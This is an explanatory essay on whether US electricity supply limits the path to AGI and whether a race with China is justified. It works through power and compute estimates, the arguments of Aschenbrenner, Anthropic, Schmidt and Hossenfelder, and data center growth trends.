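# Does the United States have enough electricity to reach AGI, and should it race to get there?

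## What do AGI, a race and an energy limit mean here?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Some people in American technology and politics argue that the United States must build it before China does, because the first country to have it could dominate the others. Critics answer that the country cannot supply enough electricity to do so, at least not by the dates those advocates have in mind. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly due to loose use of "AGI", "race" and "enough energy".

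### AGI and superintelligence

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines it as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures this by adapting the tests that psychologists use on people. The tests cover ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% would be AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories.

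Under these two tests, the same series of models can reach AGI on different dates. A model that keeps no memories between sessions fails the psychological test, yet it might outperform people at most paid work if companies gave it good written notes. Conversely, a system with the all-round abilities of one educated adult could pass the psychological test but lack the specialist knowledge of a tax lawyer or a chip designer. Hendrycks and colleagues accordingly describe their subject as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". Newer models are much stronger than GPT-5, but the two definitions remain just as different.

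People give dates for AGI that are years apart. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, recounts that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University announced its arrival in 2023, arguing that language models could already do things nobody had directly trained them to do. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of the company's new GPT-6 Astra model, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Neither gave a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses "AGI" to mean AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give such AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

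Requiring AGI to match skilled humans at nearly all intellectual work is a stricter standard than OpenAI's and a looser one than the AI Futures Project's. The choice of standard matters a great deal for electricity because, if the standard was met in 2023 or in September 2026, the United States had enough power to reach AGI. The only open question would then be how much more it needs to run AGI widely or to go beyond it.

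Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Many people now say "AGI" when they mean this, but a system's generality is separate from its capability. Musser's examples are pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, added to the confusion in a November 2026 press release by using "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers" to refer to the advanced chips that run today's AI systems (BIS, 2026).

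### From power plant to working model

Power plants feed the grid, the network of lines and substations that carries electricity to users. A data center draws power from the grid, or from generators on its own site, and distributes it to racks of servers. The servers hold specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), each of which performs trillions of calculations per second. The chips are packed close together and give off intense heat, which cooling equipment has to remove. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide for the research group Epoch AI, puts the chips' share of an AI data center's power at less than half, with cooling taking much of the rest. Published figures for the size of data centers therefore need some care, because some count the whole site's power and others count only the computing equipment's.

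Compute is the computing power used for AI. Researchers count it either in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, or in chips, usually expressed as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. FLOP measure the amount of calculation, while the number of chips determines how fast it can be done.

A training run is the computation that produces a model. Over weeks or months, chips adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts its training data well. A recent frontier run takes around 10²⁶ calculations (FLOP). Ostrovsky calculates that if everyone on Earth did one of these every second, they would need about 400 million years to finish. Companies also use compute for experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run made up less than a quarter of research and development compute spending at each of three companies: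 OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

Inference means running a finished model to answer requests or do work. A 100-word message to a free chatbot takes about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy that went into developing the model. That is less than a microwave uses in ten seconds. A request that has an AI agent reason through a task may take around 50 watt-hours, according to International Energy Agency estimates in Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026).

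Inference probably accounts for most of AI's electricity use, though companies publish too little to be sure. Our World in Data compares an estimate of 0.31 terawatt-hours for training Grok 4, a large model from Elon Musk's xAI released in 2025, with the 155 terawatt-hours that AI-focused data centers used worldwide that year. The estimate is 0.2% of that total. The comparison leaves out experiments and all other companies' training, so it can't establish inference's share. But it suggests that a country could have enough electricity to train AGI and still have too little to use it across the economy.

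### Power, energy and the peak

A gigawatt (GW) is a rate of electricity use or supply, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is an amount of electricity. One large nuclear reactor produces about 1 GW. A year has 8,760 hours, so a constant draw of 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh in a year. Using Grok 4's 0.31 TWh evenly over 90 days takes about 0.14 GW, while using it over 30 days takes about 0.43 GW, so a company that wants to finish in a third of the time needs three times the power.

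A power plant's capacity is the most it can supply at a given moment, while its generation is what it produces over time. A generator with a capacity of 1 megawatt (a thousandth of a gigawatt) produces 1 megawatt-hour if it runs at full output for an hour and 0.5 if it runs at half output, an example from the federal Energy Information Administration's (EIA) *What is the difference between electric generation capacity and electricity generation?* A plant's capacity factor is what it produces divided by what it could have produced at full output. The 2025 figures in EIA's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States* imply a capacity factor of about 90% for American nuclear plants and between 20% and 25% for large solar farms. A gigawatt of solar capacity therefore produces about a quarter as much energy as a gigawatt of nuclear capacity.

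For the country as a whole, the same figures give 1,281 GW of capacity and an average output of about 506 GW. The difference can't be treated as spare, because wind and solar plants depend on the weather, other plants need repairs, and grid operators have to match supply to demand at every moment. Demand often peaks late on a hot afternoon, when air conditioners are running. Some plants exist mainly for such hours and tend to produce less than 15% of their potential output over the year, EIA notes. A grid can therefore have plenty of energy available over a year but almost no spare capacity for a few hours.

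Data centers are hard to supply because they need high power continuously, especially during training. The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so a stoppage in one part can hold up the rest. Electricity is also cheap compared with the chips, so leaving them idle to save power is expensive. Solar output disappears at night and current battery systems run down after a few hours, which helps explain why developers in a hurry have turned to natural gas. A data center that runs at full power all year adds its whole demand to the grid's peak, unless its owner agrees to cut back when the peak occurs.

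### Four kinds of shortage

"Not enough energy for AGI" can mean four things. The broadest is a national shortage, in which American power plants together can't supply enough electricity for AI and everyone else, either over the whole year or when demand peaks. Our World in Data roughly estimates that AI-focused data centers used only about 2% of the country's electricity in 2025, so a national shortage would have to come from growth in demand.

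A site shortage means too little power in one place, even if the country has enough overall. Ostrovsky points out that the largest American power plant has a capacity of around 7 GW, while training a frontier model could require 10 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue. Companies could work around this limit by linking several data centers with fiber-optic cable to train one model across them. Whole regions can also run short. Data centers use more than a quarter of Virginia's electricity.

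In a deadline shortage, power arrives too late. Developers can turn empty land into one of the largest AI data centers in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and a grid connection can take longer. *China's AI data center catch-up hinges on three US policy scenarios* (2026), a commentary in the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES, describes American projects already held up by grid connection and environmental reviews. Delay matters because the largest data centers keep getting larger. Epoch AI finds that the record for power capacity at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, the record grows more than fivefold in two years, so a data center planned to match the record but opened two years late would have less than a fifth of the new leader's capacity. Developers can sometimes shorten the wait by spending more. For example,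 xAI installed gas turbines and brought a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days.

The United States could have all the power it wanted and still have a shortage relative to China. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, write of an "electron gap" and suggest that China's electricity boom could help it catch up in AI. That depends on what else China lacks, especially chips.

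Evidence of one of these shortages is often weak evidence of another. If finished data centers in Virginia were waiting for power, that would suggest a deadline shortage and perhaps a site shortage. It would not show that the country was short of electricity or that China was about to pull ahead.

### Racing and competing

Countries and companies compete over AI whenever they try to build better products, win customers or hire the best researchers. They race only when they aim to reach AGI first and, for the sake of speed, accept risks and sacrifices they would otherwise refuse. OpenAI made this distinction in its charter, which expressed concern about AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI before it did. A company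 that kept such a promise would still compete for customers and researchers, but it would not be racing to AGI.

For a government, racing can mean pressing for speed, subsidizing development, loosening rules and denying chips to rivals. The Trump administration's July 2025 plan, *America's AI Action Plan*, begins by declaring that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. According to AI Law Wiki's summary, also titled *America's AI Action Plan*, its measures include fewer regulatory barriers, more federal research money, faster permits for data centers and energy projects, and more federal land to build on. The White House's web page for the plan, *AI Action Plan*, says that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and security benefits. A country could win that contest by selling its technology widely, without being first to AGI.

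Chip denial works through export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent time on such chips in data centers elsewhere. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes the rule that BIS issued in November 2026 to close this loophole.

Supporting chip denial does not always mean supporting speed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, favors strict controls partly because it thinks the United States can risk slowing its own development only if China slows as well, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study of American technology controls. Huang opposes tighter controls, arguing that they would push China toward self-reliance instead of keeping it dependent on American compute. His position would leave American companies free to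 move fast while selling to China.

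## What do the racing argument and the energy objection each claim?

The racing argument is that the United States should build AGI as fast as it can because a rival would otherwise get it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, first stated it in full in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, presented a version to a House committee in *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2025). The White House built its July 2025 AI Action Plan around a race, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for a lead over China by imagining two futures. The energy objection is a reply to these arguments, especially to that of Aschenbrenner, who had estimated how much electricity his forecast would take.

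### The racing argument

None of the four sets the argument out as a list, but between them they supply every step:

1. AGI is coming, whoever builds it. Aschenbrenner expected it by 2027.
2. It will give a decisive advantage. Countries with superintelligence, Aschenbrenner wrote, will have "complete dominance over those who don't".
3. China can get it. Schmidt described China to the committee as "a determined and rapidly advancing competitor".
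4. An American lead is better than a Chinese one. Anthropic argues that elected governments should shape the rules for AI, and authoritarian ones should not.
5. Speed secures the lead. The White House wants the country to innovate "faster and more comprehensively than our competitors".
6. So the United States should race. In Schmidt's words, "We are in a race, and we must win."

Aschenbrenner holds all of this. The others hold only some of it, or hold it in a weaker form.

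Aschenbrenner arrived at 2027 by extending trends in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency (how little compute developers need to reach a given level of ability). According to Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, training compute was growing a little over threefold a year, and algorithmic efficiency was improving at about the same rate. Effective compute was therefore growing tenfold a year, which would make it 100,000 times larger five years after OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022. Aschenbrenner expected this growth to produce another jump in ability as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He also expected developers to remove handicaps such as poor memory and the inability to use other software.

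The others are vaguer about dates. Schmidt said that AGI's arrival was hard to predict but that policymakers should not wait for it. He expected the fastest progress in mathematics and programming, where an AI system can check its own answers without physical experiments. Anthropic expects "transformative AI" by 2028 and likens it to a country of geniuses in a data center. The White House plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence, so a reader could think AGI is decades away and still agree with the plan.

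Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, and that AGI matters because it would quickly lead to superintelligence. Once AI systems could do the work of AI researchers, developers could run huge numbers of them to improve AI further, perhaps taking it from human level to well beyond in months. He calls this an intelligence explosion. To illustrate the advantage it would bring, he points to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

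He argues that superintelligent researchers could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could matter as much as the coalition's lead did. He thinks such a lead would defeat even nuclear deterrence. Better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

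This is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Nobody else in the group claims as much. Anthropic expects AI to shape the military balance and to speed up work on chips, biotechnology and materials, but it is wary of the word "race", which suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. Schmidt warned of lost competitiveness, security and standing within a decade. The "dominance" in the White House plan also means much less than complete control over rivals.

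Aschenbrenner and Anthropic disagree about what holds China back. Aschenbrenner thought China could outbuild the United States and steal its algorithms. Chinese factories could already make 7-nanometer chips, the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and he considered that good enough even if China got only half to a third as much computing for its money. He expected the tighter limit to be industrial construction, above all electricity for the largest clusters (groups of chips that work together to train one model). He thought China had the advantage there because it had added roughly as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States has in total.

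Anthropic agrees that China has cheap and abundant energy, along with talent and data, but says the country lacks chips. It cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese companies keep up by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and training their models on the outputs of American ones.

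Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both prefer an American lead because of what a dictatorship could do with advanced AI. Rulers have always needed people to watch, arrest and fight for them, and those people can refuse. Aschenbrenner fears that obedient robotic police and soldiers would end the risk of coups and revolts and so make a dictatorship permanent. Anthropic makes a similar point about surveillance and repression, and adds that the Chinese government already uses AI for both. Aschenbrenner says he does not know what the right values are, but he trusts democracy because it lets people find and correct their mistakes.

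The United States can widen its lead over China by moving faster or by slowing China down. The White House wants to do both, pairing deregulation at home with stricter controls on chip exports. Schmidt asked for a small White House council, ideally under the vice president, to coordinate agencies and companies. Aschenbrenner called most urgently for tighter security, because he thought Chinese spies could easily steal the algorithms or a finished model and wipe out any lead. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), a summary from the month the essay appeared, quotes his warning that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

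Anthropic recommends closing loopholes in the chip controls, stopping Chinese companies from using the outputs of American models to copy them, and promoting exports of American AI. None of these measures requires American developers to finish their next model sooner.

### What is the lead for?

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a large enough lead that it can give some of it up for safety. He expects the intelligence explosion to be dangerous, because developers would have to control systems much smarter than themselves. During it, they might need to delay for six months, or move a large share of their compute from making AI more capable to making it trustworthy. A country two years ahead could do that and stay in front, but one only two months ahead would lose its lead, so he expects that it would press on at full speed.

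Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China and others a deal. The United States would leave their governments alone and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and they would accept limits on who could build it.

Anthropic shares the worry about a close race. In the better of its two scenarios, policymakers act in 2026, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China doesn't match them until 2029 or 2030. In the worse scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind, China uses them faster in its economy and armed forces, and Huawei and Alibaba data centers spread through poorer countries.

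Anthropic argues that such a close contest would push companies to release models without proper precautions and make governments reluctant to regulate. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks these would go better if the United States were far ahead. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of taking its beliefs about China on faith.

Safety has a different role in the other two. Schmidt wanted the United States to compete with China while talking to Beijing about dangers both countries face, such as terrorists using AI to make bioweapons. He also wanted humans to stay in control of AGI, especially where weapons are involved. But he did not argue that a lead would give the United States time to be careful.

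The White House treats safety mainly as a matter of reliability and security. It wants research into why models produce the outputs they do, because armed forces cannot depend on systems they cannot predict. It also wants federal agencies to test whether the most advanced models could help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. None of its recommended actions would slow development.

The White House and Aschenbrenner would therefore see different harms in a power shortage. If American data centers came online a year late while China kept its pace, the United States would, by the White House's account, lose customers and some of its influence over standards. By Aschenbrenner's account, it would lose half of a two-year safety margin.

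### How the idea reached Washington

American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's State Council set out to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Technology companies soon used those fears to advance their own interests. Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials that year that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman was making a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting work on technologies such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones.

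In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Schmidt chaired, called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad controls on chips and equipment in October 2022. After ChatGPT came out the next month, more officials came to believe that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to have it would dominate permanently.

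Aschenbrenner's widely read 2024 essay combined all three. The same year, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that a group of democracies scale up AI quickly while keeping advanced chips from their rivals.

The Trump administration continued the race but was divided about AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, the administration's AI czar, said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack". If that is the goal, the case for denying chips to China is weaker.

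Aschenbrenner had expected the government to take over AGI development by 2027 or 2028 and tighten its chip controls. Dubach compared the essay's forecasts with events up to May 2026 and found that those about power and computing had mostly held up, while most of the political ones had not. The government had not taken over AGI development, and in December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell some advanced chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue.

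Many of the people who spread the idea stood to gain from it, according to Transformer. Companies used it to argue for government contracts and against regulation. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after publishing, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy companies, chips and data centers. His financial stake is a reason to check his numbers, though it does not make them wrong.

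### The energy objection

The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AGI needs a certain amount of compute. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) reports that the abilities of AI models grow predictably with the compute and energy that go into training them.
2. That compute needs a certain amount of power. Aschenbrenner put the largest training cluster at 10 GW in 2028 and 100 GW in 2030.
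3. The United States cannot supply that power in time. Sabine Hossenfelder, a physicist, argued in Nautilus that only people out of touch with the real world could believe in a 100 GW cluster within six years.
4. So the timelines fail. Hossenfelder concludes that the intelligence explosion is further off than Aschenbrenner thinks.

Aschenbrenner's figures come from *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, one chapter of his essay. He started from an estimate of the cluster that trained GPT-4 and multiplied it by ten every two years, in line with the growth of training compute. An H100 chip uses 0.7 kilowatts, or about 1.4 kilowatts with its share of cooling, networking and storage. He assumed a round 1 kilowatt per chip because later chips would do somewhat more work for the same power.

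| Year | Chips (H100 equivalents) | Cost | Power | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 0.01 GW | 10,000 homes |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 0.1 GW | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW | A large nuclear reactor |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW | A small or medium-sized state |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW | Over 20% of US electricity production |

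The 2030 cluster would use 876 TWh if it ran all year, while the United States produces about 4,250 TWh a year. Each row describes one cluster, but Aschenbrenner also estimated that all the world's AI chips, including those used for inference, would need the equivalent of 20% of American electricity production by 2028 and 100% by 2030, though some of the chips would be in other countries.

The 100 GW figure was for a trillion-dollar cluster, which he thought might be for superintelligence, or for AGI if it turned out to be harder than he expected. In the same chapter, he writes that AGI would probably need a cluster costing about $100 billion, or less. He expected AGI in 2027, when the largest cluster on his trend would draw about 3 GW. Anthropic anticipated that a single training run would need 2 GW in 2027 and 5 GW in 2028. These forecasts don't establish how much power AGI would need.

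Hossenfelder uses Aschenbrenner's figures but doubts that anyone could build on that scale so fast. The 2028 cluster alone would need about ten typical power plants. She argues that a country cannot greatly increase its output of one advanced product without also increasing its output of all the components, and that at each stage people have to approve plans and move materials. As an example of how slowly this goes, she cites CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which spent $20 million and several years just planning its next collider.

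She says the other limit is data. AI companies have already trained their models on much of what is online, and a better algorithm cannot learn from information it doesn't have.

Yet she accepts much of the racing argument. She expects AI to outsmart humans before long, to start improving its own algorithms soon afterward, and to give great power to whoever controls it. But she rejects the explosion, in which AGI would transform science, industry and war within a few years. She thinks the robot workforce that Aschenbrenner imagines would take decades at best. Her article is therefore evidence against a rapid step from AGI to overwhelming power, but she does not argue that the United States lacks the electricity to reach AGI.

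### Out of reach, or only later?

People who say there isn't enough energy for AGI may mean that AGI is out of reach or that it will come later than advocates of racing expect. These claims need very different evidence.

A lack of electricity would put AGI out of reach only if AGI needed more power than the United States could ever supply at a bearable cost. That is hard to show because the amount of power AGI needs isn't fixed. A developer short of power can spread a training run over more months. More efficient chips reduce the energy a run uses, and better algorithms reduce the compute it needs. In Aschenbrenner's forecast, algorithms account for half of the yearly growth in effective compute.

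Defending this strong version requires showing that no likely combination of patience, better technology and new power plants would be enough, which Hossenfelder does not attempt.

The weaker version requires only that power arrive more slowly than the forecasts assume and that better chips and algorithms not make up the difference. An article in Lawfare reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It argues that "AGI by 2027" is too optimistic because of the limits of deep learning, the method behind today's models, but accepts that new tools and more time could overcome them.

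A claim of delay must also include a date. Proof that the country could not power AGI by 2027 would not refute a forecast of 2030, and a government would plan differently for a one-year delay than for a twenty-year one.

### Where the two arguments meet

Advocates of racing accept that the United States is short of power. Aschenbrenner called power probably the biggest constraint on the supply side and said that American generation had grown by barely 5% in a decade. Schmidt told Congress that without major expansion the energy system would become the "Achilles heel" of the country's AI ambitions. The White House says that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid.

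In July 2025 Anthropic estimated that the American AI industry would need at least 50 GW of power by 2028, including 20 to 25 GW for training the most advanced models, and said the country was not on track to supply it. Companies act as if they agree. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that getting power quickly has become the main consideration in data center investment, ahead of the price of power.

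They all conclude that the country must build more. Aschenbrenner proposed using natural gas. A 10 GW cluster would take only a few percent of American gas production. He estimated that 100 GW would require about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could drill in ten months at three wells a month each. The power plants would be harder, costing around $100 billion in total and taking about two years to build. He called the barriers "entirely self-made", meaning climate commitments, permits and regulation.

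The others have longer lists of proposals. Schmidt asked for new transmission lines, advanced nuclear power and a national effort on fusion. The White House would keep old plants open and draw on backup generators when demand peaks. Like the White House, Anthropic proposed building on federal land, and it suggested that the government could require some grid connections on national security grounds.

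Both sides agree that the United States was not on track, but they disagree about whether it can build enough in the next few years. Anthropic rejects the view that it cannot, "try as it might", though its own schedule left little room for delay. The company expected a gigawatt-scale data center to take up to two years to build, so a developer who wanted one running by 2028 needed approvals by 2026.

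If the objection is right, AGI would come later than advocates of racing expect, or not at all. Trying to go faster would also do less to secure the lead, because a company could have money, chips and government support and still have to wait for electricity. A power shortage in the United States has no bearing on the racing argument's other claims, about whether superintelligence would be decisive, whether China could build it, or whose lead would be better. Hossenfelder's version of the objection challenges more of the argument, because if AGI changed the world slowly, a country that was a year behind would have time to catch up.

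An electricity shortage only in the United States could make racing seem more urgent. Aschenbrenner already feared that China would outbuild the United States, and an advocate of racing who learned that American data centers were running late would probably ask for emergency measures. To argue against racing, defenders of the energy objection need a further claim. They could argue that something else, such as a lack of chips, would hold China back for as long, or that the extra speed the United States could achieve is too small to justify the risks of racing.

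### Is AGI inevitable?

The claim that AGI is coming, whoever builds it, sounds like a claim that AGI is inevitable. "Inevitable" can mean technically certain, meaning researchers will find a way to build AGI given enough time and compute. It can also mean certain unless states agree to stop. The energy objection bears on technical certainty. A permanent limit on power would disprove it, but a temporary limit would only delay AGI.

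Aschenbrenner relies on the other meaning when he calls a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that any government that took AGI seriously enough to sign one would also believe that falling months behind could mean falling behind forever, so it would be tempted to cheat and would expect others to do the same. He contrasts this with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of weapons each. Neither could gain much by secretly building more, whereas in his view a secret AI program could put a country permanently ahead.

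This reasoning depends on the claim that a lead of a few months would give a decisive advantage. If such a lead mattered less, cheating on a treaty would bring less benefit, and the treaty would be easier to keep.

He also thinks someone could stop AGI. His plan ends with the United States using its lead to limit who can build superintelligence, much as it helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. He believes such limits could hold after one side has won but not while the race is close. Hossenfelder also expects governments to seize control of AGI and restrict its use once they understand it, though she does not say she wants them to.

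Even if AGI is technically certain, governments still have to decide whether to build it now. If it is certain only because they will not agree to stop, then American and Chinese decisions help make it certain, and neither government can cite inevitability to show that its own decision makes no difference. An American official could still argue that China will go ahead whatever the United States does, but that claim about China's intentions needs its own evidence. Transformer argues that Beijing is more interested in spreading AI through its economy than in reaching AGI.

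## How much electricity would AGI need?

Nobody knows how much compute AGI requires. No theory predicts how much training a model needs before it can do a given job, and better algorithms keep lowering the amount. The amount also depends on the definition of AGI, since an AI that matches skilled office workers may need far less compute than one that matches top scientists. Any estimate of AGI's electricity use therefore starts from a guess about compute. But we can work out how much power a given amount of compute takes, how much compute the largest data centers can supply, and what AI systems built with that much compute can already do.

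### From compute to power

Five numbers determine the power of a training run. The number of operations in the run, divided by the number each chip completes, gives the number of chips. What each chip completes is its rated speed, times its utilization (the share of that speed it achieves in practice), times the length of the run. Multiplying the number of chips by the power each one takes, including its share of cooling and other equipment, gives the power of the whole run:

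power = operations ÷ (chip speed × utilization × duration) × power per chip

Suppose a developer wants to do 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about as many as went into training Grok 4, in 100 days on H100 chips.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 5 × 10²⁶ | Assumed |
| Chip speed | 10¹⁵ operations per second | Nvidia's rating for the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, rounded up from 0.99 × 10¹⁵ |
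| Utilization | 40% | Typical of well-run large training runs |
| Duration | 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds | Many frontier runs now last longer |
| Power per chip | 1.4 to 1.75 kilowatts | 0.7 kilowatts for the chip, plus everything else on the site |

Each chip completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in that time, so the run needs about 145,000 chips. Together they draw 0.20 to 0.25 GW, around a quarter of the output of a large nuclear reactor.

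The range comes from the last row. Aschenbrenner's figure of 1.4 kilowatts per chip implies that the chips use half of a site's power. A December 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts their share at about 40%, which would raise the total to 1.75 kilowatts per chip. Utilization is just as uncertain, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. At 30% utilization, the run would need about 193,000 chips and 0.27 to 0.34 GW.

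The example run would use 0.5 to 0.6 TWh over the 100 days. The estimate for Grok 4 is 0.31 TWh, so the result is at least the right order of magnitude. Spread over a year, the same run would need only about 40,000 chips and less than 0.07 GW.

The formula also gives the amount of compute beyond which electricity would rule out AGI. The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has been improving by about 40% a year. If that continues, a chip released in 2030 will do about 15 times as much work per unit of energy as the H100, which came out in 2022. The table gives the power needed for 100-day runs.

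| Operations | On H100s | On 2030 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 0.20–0.25 GW | About 0.015 GW |
| 10²⁸ | 4–5 GW | About 0.3 GW |
| 10³⁰ | 400–500 GW | About 30 GW |
| 10³² | 40,000–50,000 GW | About 3,000 GW |

American power plants produce about 506 GW on average. If AGI needed 10³² operations, it would be out of reach in 2030, because a 100-day run on that year's chips would take about six times that output. If it needed 10³⁰, the run would take about 30 GW for 100 days or 8 GW for a year, which would be very hard to arrange but conceivable.

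For comparison, companies had received chips equivalent to roughly 15 million H100s by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. If companies had used all these chips for one 100-day training run, the run would have completed about 5 × 10²⁸ operations.

### How big will training runs get?

In August 2025 Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electricity companies, published a forecast of the power that the largest training runs will draw. They started from the growth in training compute, which they expected to continue at four to five times a year. They then allowed for two trends that hold down power:

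- Chips do about 40% more work per unit of energy each year.
- Training runs get longer, which spreads the work out. Their length had been growing by 26% to 50% a year, but Epoch expected only 10% to 20% from then on. Many runs already lasted more than 100 days, and developers in a fast-moving field want to finish one model and start on the next.

With middle values, power grows by a factor of 4.5 ÷ 1.4 ÷ 1.15, or about 2.8, each year. Epoch's published range is 2.2 to 2.9, and the lower end is the growth rate Epoch measured in past training runs. The largest runs in 2025 drew a little over 0.1 GW, and Epoch concluded that the largest in 2030 would probably draw 4 to 16 GW.

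This is a forecast of what companies will want to build if trends continue. Epoch did not model in detail whether anyone could supply the power, and said the upper end might not be feasible. It also noted that if developers won't lengthen their training runs, compute might grow more slowly instead of power growing faster. A frontier model could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The forecast does not depend on how much compute AGI needs, so AGI could arrive well before a 4 GW run, or a 16 GW run could finish without producing it.

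Aschenbrenner's cluster for 2030 would draw 100 GW, at least six times Epoch's highest figure. Most of the difference comes from chip efficiency. He assumes a constant 1 kilowatt per H100 equivalent, so power grows as fast as compute. If chip efficiency improves by 40% a year from 2024, the same amount of computing in 2030 needs about one-seventh as much power. His cluster would then draw 13 GW, or 19 GW starting from the H100's full 1.4 kilowatts. Both figures are near the top of Epoch's range. The argument that AGI is impossible because it would need 100 GW therefore depends mostly on an assumption about chips that has already proved too pessimistic.

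### The largest data centers

Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The entries below from July 2026 onward are its projections, though by November it was describing Colossus 2, in Tennessee, as the world's largest AI data center.

| Date | Record site | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 |
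| February 2025 | Colossus 1 (SpaceXAI) | 200,000 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |
| July 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1.1 million |
| October 2027 | Goodnight (Google) | 2.0 million |
| November 2027 | QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 million |
| January 2028 | Meta Hyperion | 3.7 million |

Aschenbrenner forecast a cluster of 1 million H100 equivalents for 2026, which is very close to what happened. He forecast 10 million for 2028. Epoch's trend line would reach that number in the middle of that year, but the largest site on its list for 2028 has fewer than 4 million. Epoch's data cover only about 44% of the world's AI compute, so the list could be missing a larger site.

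The record for power among these sites has grown 2.3-fold a year, doubling every ten months, while the record for computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year. A yearly improvement of 40% in chips' computing per watt would account for about that difference. The growth in power also gives some support to the 2025 forecast with EPRI, since 2.3 is within the forecast's range, though near the bottom.

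Amazon built a site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, that draws 1.1 GW, according to Epoch figures reported by the website Tech Jack Solutions. It was one of the record holders for power in early 2026 and draws about five times as much as the example run. If the record keeps doubling every ten months, some site will pass 4 GW before the end of 2027, two years before the earliest date Epoch forecasts for a single run of that size.

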